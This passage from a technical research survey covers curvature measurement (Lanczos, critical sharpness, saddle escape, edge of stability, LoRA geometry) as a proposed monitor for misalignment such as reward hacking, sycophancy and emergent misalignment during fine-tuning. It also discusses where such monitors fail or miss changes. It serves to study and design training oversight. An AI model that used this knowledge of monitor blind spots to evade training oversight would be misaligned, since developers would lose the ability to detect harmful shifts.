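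Rounding errors gradually make the Lanczos vectors less perpendicular, and T then acquires duplicate "ghost" eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues saw accuracy deteriorate at around 100 steps. Storing every earlier vector and removing its direction again from each new one corrects these errors, but takes a lot of memory. Their 1,200 vectors for the 150-million-parameter model occupied about 750 GB across 16 GPUs. Fifty fp32 vectors would need 1.4 TB for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 16 GB for low-rank adapters with 80 million parameters.

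Storing the vectors in 16 bits halves the memory. Granziol and Juarev saw little change when they did this with bf16 on Pythia-160M. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with fp16, a different 16-bit format, in their much longer runs.

The spectrum of the 120-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about negative curvature. Granziol and Juarev ran only ten Lanczos steps, without restoring perpendicularity, on sequences of 64 tokens. They found very large negative eigenvalues and suggested that the model had not memorized the text, though they call the plot only indicative. Rounding is also a concern. With their ε of 10⁻⁴, a random starting vector of length 1 changes a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than the gap between adjacent fp32 numbers near 0.02. The run shows that the computation fits on current hardware, but the eigenvalues need checking with a larger ε.

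### Spectral density and trace

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the distribution of all the eigenvalues. It runs Lanczos from a random vector and weights each eigenvalue of T by the squared first entry of its eigenvector. In the example the weights are ½ and ½, which correctly puts half of the eigenvalues at 10 and half at −1. For a large network, each weight estimates the share of eigenvalues near that value. Researchers usually average over several random vectors, but Meterez and colleagues found that one was enough and that extra Lanczos steps were a better use of compute.

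Podorozhny uses these weights to calculate the negative spectral mass, the share of eigenvalues below −0.1% of the largest one. The cutoff excludes the many eigenvalues near zero, whose signs are mostly noise. By the rule of thumb above, Podorozhny's 96 steps are enough to resolve eigenvalues that small, but 50 steps are slightly too few. A share is a poor way to detect a few important directions, because if 100 eigenvalues of a 7-billion-parameter model become strongly negative, the negative mass rises by only about 10⁻⁸. Podorozhny also starts Lanczos from the gradient instead of a random vector, so that the weights measure how much of the gradient lies along directions of negative curvature. This is more useful for predicting where training will go next.

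Hutchinson's method estimates the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. It draws a vector z whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computes z'Hz and averages over many draws. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) uses 100 draws for an image classifier. The trace is a reasonable summary of overall curvature but a bad detector of negative curvature, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. The example has a trace of 9, the same as a bowl with eigenvalues 9 and 0.

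All of these algorithms also work on the Hessian as rescaled by Adam. The software divides each entry of v by the square root of Adam's scale for that parameter, computes the Hessian-vector product, and divides each entry of the result by the same square root. This requires the optimizer's state, so developers need to save it with every checkpoint they may want to measure.

### Measuring one layer at a time

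Estimating curvature separately for each layer saves memory and time. Lee and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue for a single layer's adapter in about ten minutes on one GPU. Treating layers separately ignores how the slope of the loss in one layer changes when another layer's weights change. Approximations that set all these cross-layer terms to zero are called block-diagonal.

Granziol and Juarev tested the approximation by multiplying random vectors by the full Hessian and by each layer's block alone, then comparing the products. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model on ordinary text, the average relative error was 0.94 and the cosine similarity was 0.31. Replacing the true product with zeros would give a relative error of 1. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model in a code fine-tuning experiment, the error was 1.21 and the similarity was almost zero.

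The first result is strong evidence against the approximation, but the second could partly reflect noise. Fine-tuning used mixed precision, and the two products differed by only 0.004 on average, less than the theoretical bf16 error of 10⁻². Two unrelated noise vectors of equal length would give a relative error of about 1.4 and a similarity of zero.

*A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues, 2020) found that, in image classifiers, the spectrum of each layer largely resembled that of the whole network. This seems to conflict with the finding above, but both can be true because two matrices with similar spectra can still give very different products with the same vector.

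A monitor that measures curvature block by block can miss saddle points whose negative curvature appears only when parameters from different blocks change together. For example, the loss log(1 + e^(−ab)) has a saddle point at the origin, but its curvature there is zero in a alone and in b alone. A negative eigenvalue within one block proves that the full Hessian has one at least as negative, but the full Hessian can have a negative eigenvalue even when no block does. Low-rank adapters also multiply two matrices together, so at the very least both matrices of an adapter belong in the same block, as in the measurements by Lee and colleagues.

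### How much data a stable estimate needs

A modest amount of data seems to be enough to estimate the largest eigenvalues. Lee and colleagues compared subsets of a mathematics dataset with a reference sample of 10,000 examples and found that about 500 examples gave a stable estimate of the largest eigenvalue for one adapter. Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change in the Pythia-160M spectrum when they used 30 times as much data. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between eigenvalues estimated from 10 million and 100 million tokens, even very small ones.

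The most negative eigenvalue is harder to estimate. Cai and colleagues point out that mini-batch estimates of it are too low on average. Suppose the loss on half of the data has a diagonal Hessian with entries 1 and −1, and the loss on the other half has one with entries −1 and 1. Each Hessian has a smallest eigenvalue of −1, but their average is zero, so the full loss has no curvature. Cai and colleagues avoid the bias with a form of power iteration that uses many batches.

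A check that needs less compute uses two separate batches. The monitor finds the most negative direction v on the first batch, then computes v'Hv on the second with one more Hessian-vector product. On average, the result equals the full loss's curvature along v, which can't be lower than the smallest eigenvalue of the full loss's Hessian. If the result is clearly negative, the negative curvature is not an artifact of the first batch.

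None of these experiments tested how many examples are needed to estimate the smallest eigenvalue of a fine-tuning loss, or any eigenvalue of a reinforcement-learning objective. The estimate from 500 examples should therefore not be applied to either.

### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues estimate curvature without Hessian-vector products. They take the update direction that training already computes and look for the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which a step in that direction would raise the loss. They define critical sharpness as 2/η_c.

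The search starts from the previous estimate of η_c and doubles or halves the learning rate until the loss crosses its current value. It then bisects the interval until its ends differ by less than about 6%. This usually takes five or six forward passes and no backward passes, so it doesn't need the second derivative that FlashAttention lacks. The first search may take longer because it has no previous estimate.

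If the loss is roughly quadratic along the step and the update is plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. It can't exceed the sharpness, and equals it only when the gradient lies entirely along the direction of highest curvature. For Adam, the same relation holds approximately with the rescaled Hessian.

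The two measures can also change at different times. When Kalra and colleagues trained a small image classifier on its full dataset, sharpness rose steadily while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. Someone trying to identify when the loss landscape changed would therefore get a different answer from each measure.

The main weakness of critical sharpness is that it misses negative curvature away from the update direction. In the toy run that starts at x = 1, y = 0.001, its initial value is 10, which gives no sign of the downward bend along y. By step 14 the update points mostly along y, and the average curvature along the update has turned negative. The line search then fails to find η_c because no step, however large, raises the loss. It doesn't return a negative number because critical sharpness can't be negative by definition.

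This failure comes almost 90 steps before the loss falls noticeably, so it would be a useful warning in the toy run, which has no mini-batch noise. But if noise kept the gradient along x at half its size along y, the average would be an unremarkable 1.2, even though the gradient pointed mostly along y, the direction of negative curvature.

### Measuring one loss while training on another

Relative critical sharpness uses the same search but evaluates a different loss from the one used to compute the update. Kalra and colleagues used it to choose how much pre-training text to include when training OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, on mathematics. As the share of pre-training text rose, the relative critical sharpness of the pre-training loss fell, and above about 70% the mathematics and general-knowledge losses were sharper. A mix with about 70% pre-training text should allow the largest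 learning rate without harming any of the tasks.

They then trained the model on a billion tokens with various mixes and learning rates. Mathematics scores were highest with little pre-training text and a high learning rate, but those settings reduced general knowledge. The best compromise was at about 60%, close to the prediction. A curvature measurement taken before training therefore helped to predict a side effect of training. However, the experiment covered only one model, and the prediction was of the best mix, not the step at which general knowledge would start to decline.

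A safety monitor could replace the pre-training loss with a loss on held-out examples of good behaviour. The result would need careful reading. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the held-out loss, and let training subtract ηu from the parameters, where u is the update direction. To second order, relative critical sharpness is

u'Hu / g'u.

The measure rises when the curvature u'Hu rises, but also when g'u falls because the two losses no longer decrease in the same direction. If g'u is negative, even the smallest step raises the held-out loss, so η_c is zero and the measure is infinite whatever the curvature. In the theory of Springer and colleagues, g'u starts close to zero, so the measure would be very large or infinite from the first step. A monitor should therefore record g'u and u'Hu separately. One gradient and one Hessian-vector product of the held-out loss are enough to compute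 both.

### A cost budget

Suppose a developer measures curvature every 100 training steps, on a probe batch the size of a training batch, and each training step takes one gradient pass (a forward pass and a backward pass). A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so six forward passes take about as much compute as two gradient passes.

| Measurement | Cost in gradient passes | Increase in gradient cost |
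|---|---|---|
| Critical sharpness, six forward passes | 2 | 2% |
| Curvature along one chosen direction | 2 | 2% |
| 50 steps of Lanczos or power iteration | 100 | 100% |
| Hutchinson trace, 100 draws | 200 | 200% |

Fifty Lanczos steps double the compute the run uses for gradients. If a probe batch a tenth of the size gives a stable estimate, the increase falls to 10%. Curvature along the update direction takes the same compute as critical sharpness but also has a sign, so it is the better choice where the software can compute it accurately.

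Measuring curvature adds proportionally more compute to a short fine-tuning run. In Schreiber and Goldstein's 43-step insecure-code run, fifty Lanczos steps at each of eight checkpoints would take 800 gradient passes, nearly 19 times as many as the training. Critical sharpness would add about 56% to the training compute. It needs six forward passes at each checkpoint, which with adapters take about as much compute as three gradient passes, because the backward pass does not compute gradients for the frozen weights. For a run this short, the total compute may be small enough to make even the Lanczos measurements practical.

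In reinforcement learning, the model also generates responses, known as rollouts. Suppose generating and scoring a batch takes as long as three gradient passes. A hundred training steps then take as long as 400 gradient passes. If the monitor reuses responses already generated for training, 50 Lanczos steps add 25% to that time and measuring critical sharpness adds 0.5%.

Generating new responses for both sides of every finite difference would raise the compute for those 50 Lanczos steps from 100 gradient passes to the equivalent of 400, as much as the hundred training steps use. It would also ruin the estimate, because subtracting the two gradients and dividing by 2ε, with ε at 10⁻³, multiplies their sampling noise by about 700. The monitor should instead keep the responses fixed and weight each one by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which preserves both terms of the reward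 Hessian. A separate set of probe prompts needs new responses only once per measurement, which adds less than 1% to the compute for the hundred training steps if the set is the size of a training batch.

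## Interpreting negative curvature and escape from saddle points

Negative eigenvalues are common in networks that are training normally, and most of them never lead to a visible escape. A negative eigenvalue alone is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is about to leave its current solution.

### What measured spectra look like

The early measurements came from image classifiers with only thousands of parameters. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of a network with 28 million. Most eigenvalues clustered near zero, forming the "bulk", and a few large positive ones stood apart. There were roughly as many of these outliers as image classes. Some negative eigenvalues remained after hundreds of passes through the training data, even with a carefully tuned learning rate.

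Papyan also split the Hessian into its Gauss-Newton part and the part that depends on prediction errors. The outliers came from the Gauss-Newton part. The error part produced most of the bulk, and on one set of test images its eigenvalues lay almost symmetrically around zero. We would therefore expect a tail of small negative eigenvalues in any network that still makes errors.

Language models have a similar spectrum. Meterez and colleagues studied a 150-million-parameter model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. At small and medium batch sizes, it had roughly one large eigenvalue per vocabulary token, mostly belonging to the layer that turns the model's internal representation into token scores. This fits the older result, since each token acts as a class. The remaining eigenvalues shrank according to a power law. The spectrum barely changed between the midpoint and the end of training, although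 the model was still learning.

Cai and colleagues checked more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pre-training runs and found negative curvature throughout pre-training. They call this state the edge of convexity, because the negative eigenvalues are usually small compared with the largest positive one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *WinQ* that the transformer layers of the ordinary pretrained LLaMA-3-1B, an open language model, have a balanced mix of positive and negative eigenvalues. The findings are compatible, because Cai and colleagues compared the sizes of the most extreme eigenvalues, while Li and colleagues looked at how many had each sign.

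An alarm triggered by any negative eigenvalue would therefore go off before the first step of fine-tuning, in both good and bad runs. Counting the negative eigenvalues doesn't help much either, because most are close to zero, where numerical error can change their signs.

### How fast gradient descent leaves a saddle

In the two-parameter example, each step of gradient descent multiplied y by 1 + η. More generally, suppose v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −m, where m is positive, and let d be the distance along v from the point where the slope in that direction is zero. Each step multiplies d by 1 + ηm, so after t steps,

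d(t) = d(0)(1 + ηm)^t ≈ d(0)e^(ηmt).

When ηm is small, growth by a factor of K takes about ln(K)/(ηm) steps. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, thousandfold growth takes about 69,000 steps if the eigenvalue is −10 and about 690 if it is −1,000. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code run lasted 43 steps. For plain gradient descent to produce thousandfold growth in 43 steps at this learning rate, the eigenvalue would have to be about −17,000.

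A fine-tuning run rarely starts at a saddle point, because the gradient of the new loss is usually not zero. If the slope along v has size g at the start, the run moves a distance of

(g/m)(e^(ηmt) − 1)

along v. While ηmt is small, this is about ηgt, the distance it would move with no curvature at all. For an eigenvalue of −10 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, negative curvature adds only 5% to the distance covered in the first 1,000 steps. A short run can therefore move a long way along a direction of negative curvature simply because the loss slopes that way.

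The formula also assumes that v and m stay constant as the parameters move. Cai and colleagues tested the consequences by simulating training on a quadratic approximation of the loss around a fixed checkpoint. Negative curvature made the simulated parameters diverge at any learning rate, while the real training run remained stable. The prediction of exponential growth is therefore only local, and a monitor that extrapolated it over thousands of steps would predict escapes that do not occur.

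### Adam, weight decay and gradient noise

With Adam, the relevant eigenvalues are those of the rescaled Hessian, which can be far larger in magnitude than the raw ones. If every parameter involved in v has an Adam scale of 10⁻⁴, a raw eigenvalue of −0.1 becomes −1,000. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, thousandfold growth then takes about 690 steps, compared with 6.9 million for plain gradient descent.

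This calculation treats Adam's scale as fixed, but as the run moves along v, the gradient in that direction grows, and so does the scale that Adam divides by. Adam also rarely moves a parameter by much more than η in one step, so over 690 steps it would move each parameter by at most about 0.007. Growth must therefore change from exponential to closer to linear once the escaping direction dominates the gradient.

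Momentum slows fast escapes but doesn't stop them. Adam usually gives the previous average gradient a weight of 0.9, which reduces a growth factor of 1.2 per step to about 1.11. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, can stop a slow escape. Cai and colleagues show that it adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian. With a weight decay of 0.1, a rescaled eigenvalue of −0.05 becomes +0.05.

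Rescaling can also produce very large negative eigenvalues in directions that hardly matter. Meterez and colleagues found that the eigenvectors for their most negative rescaled eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the first weight matrices of the model's feed-forward blocks. They suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active. The gradients for such a neuron's weights are nearly always zero, so Adam's scale for those weights becomes tiny, and dividing by it inflates the curvature. They have not confirmed this, but the possibility is a good reason to record the raw curvature along v as well as the rescaled value, and to note which layers v involves.

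Mini-batch noise prevents a run from resting exactly on a saddle point. Suppose the gradient noise along v has standard deviation σ and is independent from step to step. Starting from zero displacement, the typical distance after t steps is

σ√(η(e^(2ηmt) − 1)/(2m)).

Displacement along a direction of negative curvature is at first about ησ√t, the same as the random walk that noise would produce in a flat direction. With an eigenvalue of −10 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, exponential growth only takes over after roughly 5,000 steps. Noise therefore starts the escape, but it also makes the early steps hard to distinguish from random motion in a flat direction.

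### Plateaus and drops in networks with small weights

The best-developed theory of escape concerns networks that start with very small weights. An example is a three-layer network with one weight per layer, a, b and c, and loss (abc − 1)²/2. At the origin, the gradient and Hessian are both zero, yet the loss falls if all three weights grow together.

Suppose all three weights start at 0.01, the steps are very small, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The weights take 90 units of time to reach 0.1, while the loss falls by only 0.2%. The loss then falls by more than 90% in the next 10 units. The most negative eigenvalue goes from −0.02 to −0.2 in the first 90 units, so in this example its growth in magnitude would be a useful early warning of the drop in loss.

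Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, work out how long such a plateau lasts. In their networks the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the other layers start at ordinary size. Their result is:

| Number of small layers, r | Escape time grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| 1 | a constant |
| 2 | ln(1/ε) |
| 3 or more | ε^(−(r−2)) |

With four small layers, making the initial weights ten times smaller makes the plateau a hundred times longer. The escape time is inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and targets. The total number of layers affects only the constants. After one constant was fitted for each r at a single value of ε, the law closely predicted the escape times measured in experiments at other values of ε.

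They also point out that the Hessian at such a saddle need not have a negative eigenvalue, as in the three-layer example. A monitor might therefore find no negative curvature at the start of a plateau that ends in an abrupt drop in loss. The proof covers fully connected networks with smooth activation functions and a single output, trained on squared error with infinitesimally small steps. In that setting, the network learns several features of the target together in fixed proportions as it leaves the saddle, instead of one at a time.

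ReLU networks, whose activation function replaces negative values with zero, need a different treatment because their loss has no Hessian at the origin. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) uses escape directions instead of eigenvectors. These are directions along which the parameters can grow in a straight line. While the weights are still small, their direction settles much faster than their size grows. In the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one, meaning that each weight matrix is nearly the product of one column and one row. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then passes through a sequence of saddles, with the network becoming more complex at each one.

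Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied later saddles, at which some neurons still have almost no incoming or outgoing weight. They proved that a run starting close to one of these saddles stays nearby for a long time while the small weights settle into a direction. In experiments, the run then moved close to another saddle of the same kind. They describe the full sequence of saddles in deep networks as an open problem.

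### Why a pretrained model is different

The central assumption of saddle-to-saddle theory is that weights start close to zero, which isn't true when fine-tuning a pretrained model. Kumar and Haupt contrast small initialization with large initialization, where the weights stay close to their starting values and training is nearly linear. The theory doesn't describe that large-initialization regime.

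An experiment by Meterez and colleagues suggests that late pre-training can also be close to linear. At each checkpoint they replaced the network with its linear approximation and trained that for a further 10% of the token budget, keeping the cross-entropy loss. The approximation lost accuracy almost immediately when it started 10% of the way through pre-training, but when it started at 90% it predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for the entire period. Its loss is convex and has no saddle points, so it could reproduce this late stretch of learning without escaping from one.

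This evidence comes from continued training on the same kind of text, whereas fine-tuning data may differ sharply from the pre-training data and move the model outside the region where a linear approximation works. Even so, we can't assume that a new behaviour requires escaping a saddle point. A plateau followed by a jump doesn't prove that there was a saddle either, because grokking produces similar curves, and a tendency that grows smoothly looks abrupt if a test only detects it above some threshold.

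### Saddle points in quantization-aware training

The strongest claim that large language models get stuck near saddles comes from work on quantization-aware training, which trains full-precision weights but rounds them to a few bits when computing the model's outputs, so that the model still works well after rounding. Li and colleagues applied this method to LLaMA-3-1B at precisions from one to four bits and found that progress slowed after about 10,000 steps.

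At 3-bit precision, the share of eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 rose from 7% at the start to 41% after 80,000 steps. The share reached 63% at 1-bit precision, where even the largest eigenvalue had a magnitude below 1. Positive and negative eigenvalues both remained common and the gradient was small, so Li and colleagues concluded that the weights were in a flat region around saddle points.

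The mix of positive and negative eigenvalues can't support this conclusion alone, since the ordinary pretrained model has one too. The small gradient is better evidence, but the distance to a point of zero slope also depends on the curvature. In the quadratic approximation, that distance along an eigenvector is g/|λ|, where g is the slope and λ is the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalues shrink along with the gradient, the point may be no closer than before.

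Li and colleagues also tried to speed up the escape. Their method periodically moves the full-precision weights partway towards their rounded values and adds random noise to the weights when computing gradients. At 2-bit precision, moving the weights 40% of the way raised the largest eigenvalue magnitude by 84%. The full method made training 1.5 to 4 times as fast. This supports the idea that flatness was slowing training, although bringing the weights closer to their rounded values could also help for other reasons. Leaving the flat region made the model better, so even a confirmed escape is not a sign of harm.

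### Negative curvature built into LoRA

LoRA creates negative curvature of its own. The usual setup starts one of the adapter's two matrices at zero and the other at small random values, so that the adapter initially changes nothing. With one number in place of each matrix, the loss

L = (ba − 1)²/2

describes an adapter that has to learn the value 1. At b = 0 and a = 0.1, the second derivative is 0.01 in b and zero in a, and the mixed derivative is −1. The eigenvalues are therefore about 1.005 and −0.995.

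If the adapter has to learn −1 instead, the eigenvalues are the same. Strong negative curvature is present at the start whether the model is being trained to help the user or harm them. It is absent only if the target is zero, when there is nothing to learn. The loss also has a slope of −0.1 along b at the starting point, so that point is not a saddle.

The same thing happens with full matrices. Let the adapter add BA to a weight matrix, with B = 0 at the start. Changing A alone has no effect on the model, so the block of the Hessian for A is zero. The mixed derivatives between A and B come from the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix. Unless that gradient is zero, the Hessian has a zero diagonal block with nonzero entries beside it, and any symmetric matrix of this form has a negative eigenvalue.

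This eigenvalue's change from negative to positive is no more informative. In the example, it happens once ba exceeds one third, when the adapter has learned a third of its target. By the end of successful training, the eigenvalues are about 2 and 0. Even in an ordinary run, a monitor would therefore record strong negative curvature, then movement away from the starting point, then a positive spectrum.

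Curvature measured in the adapter's own parameters also depends on how the product is split between the two matrices. The pairs a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same model, but the sharpness is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Both problems disappear if the monitor measures the Hessian with respect to the merged weights. In terms of w = ba, the loss is (w − 1)²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. For a real adapter, the monitor can add BA to the original weights and measure curvature along the changes the adapter makes to them.

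Some negative curvature in LoRA runs does not come from this construction. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026, *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*) trained adapters to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the Hessian within a shared set of 24 directions and found eight negative eigenvalues at the start. The number of negative eigenvalues and the size of the most negative one were identical for every adapter rank, which suggests that these eigenvalues did not depend on how the adapter was factored.

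By the middle of training, the negative eigenvalues had all disappeared at ranks 64, 128 and 256, while one or two weak ones remained at rank 4. At the end of training, none remained with a balanced dataset, but an average of 4.3 remained when the data were heavily skewed towards a few kinds of example. The number of negative eigenvalues can therefore change with the rank or the data mix, even in a harmless classification task.

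Zhang and colleagues also prove that if a LoRA adapter's rank is high enough, any point with zero gradient and no negative curvature is the best possible fit to the training data. The required rank depends on how much the curvature varies across low-rank changes to the weights. If the largest curvature is three times the smallest, the adapter needs more than four times the rank of the best solution. The theorem covers a single adapted matrix with weight decay. Under these conditions, negative curvature at a point with zero gradient shows that the adapter could fit its data better. Whether a better fit would make the model more or less aligned depends on the data.

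### What an escape signature needs

To use negative curvature as a warning sign, researchers have to link a particular direction of negative curvature to how the parameters move during fine-tuning, and then link that movement to the model's behaviour. This takes three separate tests.

The monitor should find the same direction of negative curvature at several checkpoints. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) points out that individual eigenvectors can rotate or swap order during training even when the space they span stays the same. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues of −1 and −0.9 at one checkpoint and −0.9 and −1 at the next. The eigenvectors for the most negative eigenvalue are then perpendicular at the two checkpoints, although both directions still have negative curvature.

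It is therefore better to save v from the earlier checkpoint and measure how much of it lies in the span of the few most negative eigenvectors at the later one. One Hessian-vector product also shows whether the curvature along v is still negative. In an adapter with 80 million parameters, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.0001, so an overlap of 0.1 is far above chance.

*The displacement along it grows.* Once the monitor has saved v, it can compute v'(θ(t) − θ(0)) at each later checkpoint, where θ(t) is the list of parameters at step t. This takes only a dot product. The monitor should choose v first, because a direction chosen from the later movement will always appear to have a large displacement.

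Steady movement could come from an ordinary slope, so the monitor should check whether the displacement accelerates and whether its growth rate roughly matches η times the size of the eigenvalue. Under Adam, this match is plausible only early in the escape. Movement along a direction with too much positive curvature can also grow, but it changes sign from one step to the next, as x did in the two-parameter example. Checkpoints saved only every few hundred steps would miss these sign changes, so the monitor also needs checkpoints from a few consecutive steps.

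*Moving the weights along the eigenvector v changes the behaviour.* A developer can take the model at the time of the alarm, shift its weights along v by about the displacement expected over the next few hundred steps, and test the result. Both v and −v need testing because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, although the run's own displacement shows which way it is heading. If the behaviour has already appeared, subtracting the displacement along v should weaken it.

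The comparison should include random directions with the same length in each layer as the direction being tested, because a large enough change to the weights will damage any model. It should also include an ordinary task, so that a model that is merely incoherent doesn't count as misaligned. The spectra described above were reported without such a test, so they don't link any direction of negative curvature to reward hacking, sycophancy or emergent misalignment.

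Even a monitor that applies all three tests will miss changes that don't involve negative curvature. In the earlier example, the model's log-odds of a harmful response are a + b on coding prompts and b on all others, starting from a = 0 and b = −3. If a falls by 2 as b rises by 2, the loss on coding prompts stays constant along the path, so its curvature in that direction is zero, but the share of harmful responses to other prompts rises from 4.7% to 27%.

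## Ruling out the optimizer and training settings

A falling learning rate or a change in Adam's per-parameter scales can raise a model's sharpness. Training settings also affect how misaligned a fine-tuned model becomes. Curvature and misbehaviour can therefore rise together even though neither predicts the other. A monitor's designer has to rule this out before treating a rise in curvature as a warning.

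### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

As in the two-parameter example, each step of gradient descent on a quadratic loss multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. This factor has to stay between −1 and 1 or the distance will grow, so a positive λ can be at most 2/η.

According to Cai and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and then hovers there when every step of a neural network's training uses the full dataset. Researchers call the rise progressive sharpening and the phase after it the edge of stability. In that phase, the loss rises on some steps but still falls over longer periods.

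The loss L = sx²/2 − cs shows how a run can stay at the limit without diverging. Here x and s are both parameters, c is a small positive constant, and the curvature along x is s. While x is close to zero, each step raises s by about ηc. Once s passes the limit, 2/η, x overshoots zero by more at every step. The slope of L in s is x²/2 − c, so when x² exceeds 2c, each step lowers s. Once s is back below 2/η, x shrinks again. Meterez and colleagues cite work that attributes the same self-correction in real networks to the cubic term of the loss, which is sx²/2 in this example.

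At the edge of stability, sharpness depends mainly on the learning rate, so changing the learning rate can cause false alarms. Sharpness can also fail to reveal a real change in the loss landscape, because self-correction pushes it back down.

### The limit for Adam

For Adam, the relevant λ is the preconditioned sharpness. Adam also replaces the current gradient with a running average m, which gives the previous average a weight of β1. At the stability limit, the displacement q along the top eigenvector changes sign at every step and keeps the same size. The gradient λq changes sign too, so the running average cancels most of it. Since the previous average was −m, we have m = −β1m + (1 − β1)λq, and therefore

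m = λq(1 − β1)/(1 + β1).

Weight decay of strength γ shrinks q by a factor of 1 − ηγ, and the step then subtracts ηm. The result has to be −q, which gives (1 − ηγ)q − ηm = −q. Substituting m gives the limit derived by Kalra and colleagues:

λ = (2/η − γ)(1 + β1)/(1 − β1).

With β1 = 0.9, the last fraction is 19. A learning rate of 10⁻⁵ without weight decay gives a limit of 3.8 million, and halving the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶ raises it to 7.6 million. Learning-rate decay alone can therefore double the preconditioned sharpness of a run at the edge. Weight decay barely matters, since a strength of 0.1 lowers either limit by only 1.9.

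Momentum affects the limit much more. Raising β1 from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the limit from 3.8 million to 7.8 million, a slightly larger increase than halving the learning rate would give. Some implementations of gradient descent add up past gradients instead of averaging them, which makes the limit without weight decay 2(1 + β1)/η. Comparing sharpness with a theoretical limit therefore requires knowing which convention the software uses.

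### Sharpness under a learning-rate schedule

Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style models with about 100 million parameters at three peak learning rates. Preconditioned sharpness fell as the learning rate increased during warmup, stayed near the limit while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decreased. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern at a somewhat lower level.

Many fine-tuning runs use a short warmup followed by a linear decay of the learning rate to zero. The stability limit on curvature is lowest at the end of the warmup. It has doubled by the time the learning rate has halved, and is ten times as high when the rate is a tenth of its peak. If the run is at the edge of stability, a monitor that takes its baseline at the end of the warmup will almost certainly record a rise in curvature later.

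The largest models in the study were public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. Their critical sharpness dropped early in pre-training, then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens and a further 50 billion tokens of mid-training. After its warmup, the learning rate fell in both stages. We would expect this pattern if the schedule were driving sharpness, but the checkpoints include no constant-rate run for comparison, so progressive sharpening could also account for some of the rise. The measurements used batches about 60 times smaller than those in training, and Kalra and colleagues had to reconstruct Adam's state because they had no access to the original.

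Mid-training also produced a sudden jump in accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems, from 25% to 58% at one checkpoint. Sharpness had already been rising for trillions of tokens, so the rise gave no indication of when the jump would come.

Sharpness can also respond late to a change in the learning-rate schedule. When Cai and colleagues abruptly lowered the learning rate, training left the edge of stability. In some runs it returned to the edge as training continued, but after larger drops it did not return before the run ended. A rise in sharpness can therefore come well after the learning-rate cut that allowed it, so a constant learning rate around the time of the alarm doesn't rule out the schedule as the cause.

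These results come from pre-training and mid-training. A fine-tuning run of a few dozen steps may end long before its sharpness reaches the limit, in which case the formula gives only an upper bound on the sharpness.

### Batch size

Small batches can make training unstable even when the sharpness of the full loss is below 2/η. Suppose η = 1, half of the mini-batches have curvature 0 along x, and the other half have curvature 3. The average is 1.5, which is below the limit of 2. But each step multiplies x by either 1 or −2, so x grows in magnitude.

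Cai and colleagues looked for the edge by repeating their quadratic simulations at slightly different learning rates. Runs with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences spent much of training at the edge, while runs with 256 spent less time there. The learning rate, weight decay and Adam's averaging also changed with the batch size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

Meterez and colleagues argue that the edge exists at small batch sizes too, but that simulations of at most 50 steps process too few tokens to detect it. They varied the learning rate and the batch size in their own simulations. Stability depended mainly on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size for models trained with batches of 1 or 64, and on the learning rate alone for models trained with batches of 1,024. Two fine-tuning runs with the same learning rate and dataset may therefore settle at different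 levels of sharpness if their batch sizes differ.

### Gradient clipping

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set length c to length c, so no step of plain gradient descent can be longer than ηc, where η is the learning rate. If sharpness exceeds 2/η, x bounces across the valley by a fixed distance instead of diverging, so sharpness can stay above that limit.

The effect of clipping is easier to miss under Adam. If clipping halves every gradient, the scales Adam divides the gradients by also halve, so the updates stay almost the same. But the measured preconditioned sharpness doubles, because the software divides the Hessian, which clipping doesn't change, by the halved scales. If harmful data produces larger gradients than benign data, clipping alone could make the harmful run look sharper. The monitor should therefore log how much clipping shrinks the gradient at each step.

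### LoRA rank and initialization

LoRA multiplies the product BA of its two matrices by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting the developer chooses. For a single input, the largest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue for B at the start of training is roughly proportional to r(α/r)², or α²/r. Doubling the rank therefore halves this eigenvalue if α stays fixed, but doubles it if α doubles too. Researchers comparing curvature across ranks need to report how α changed, or measure curvature with respect to the merged weights.

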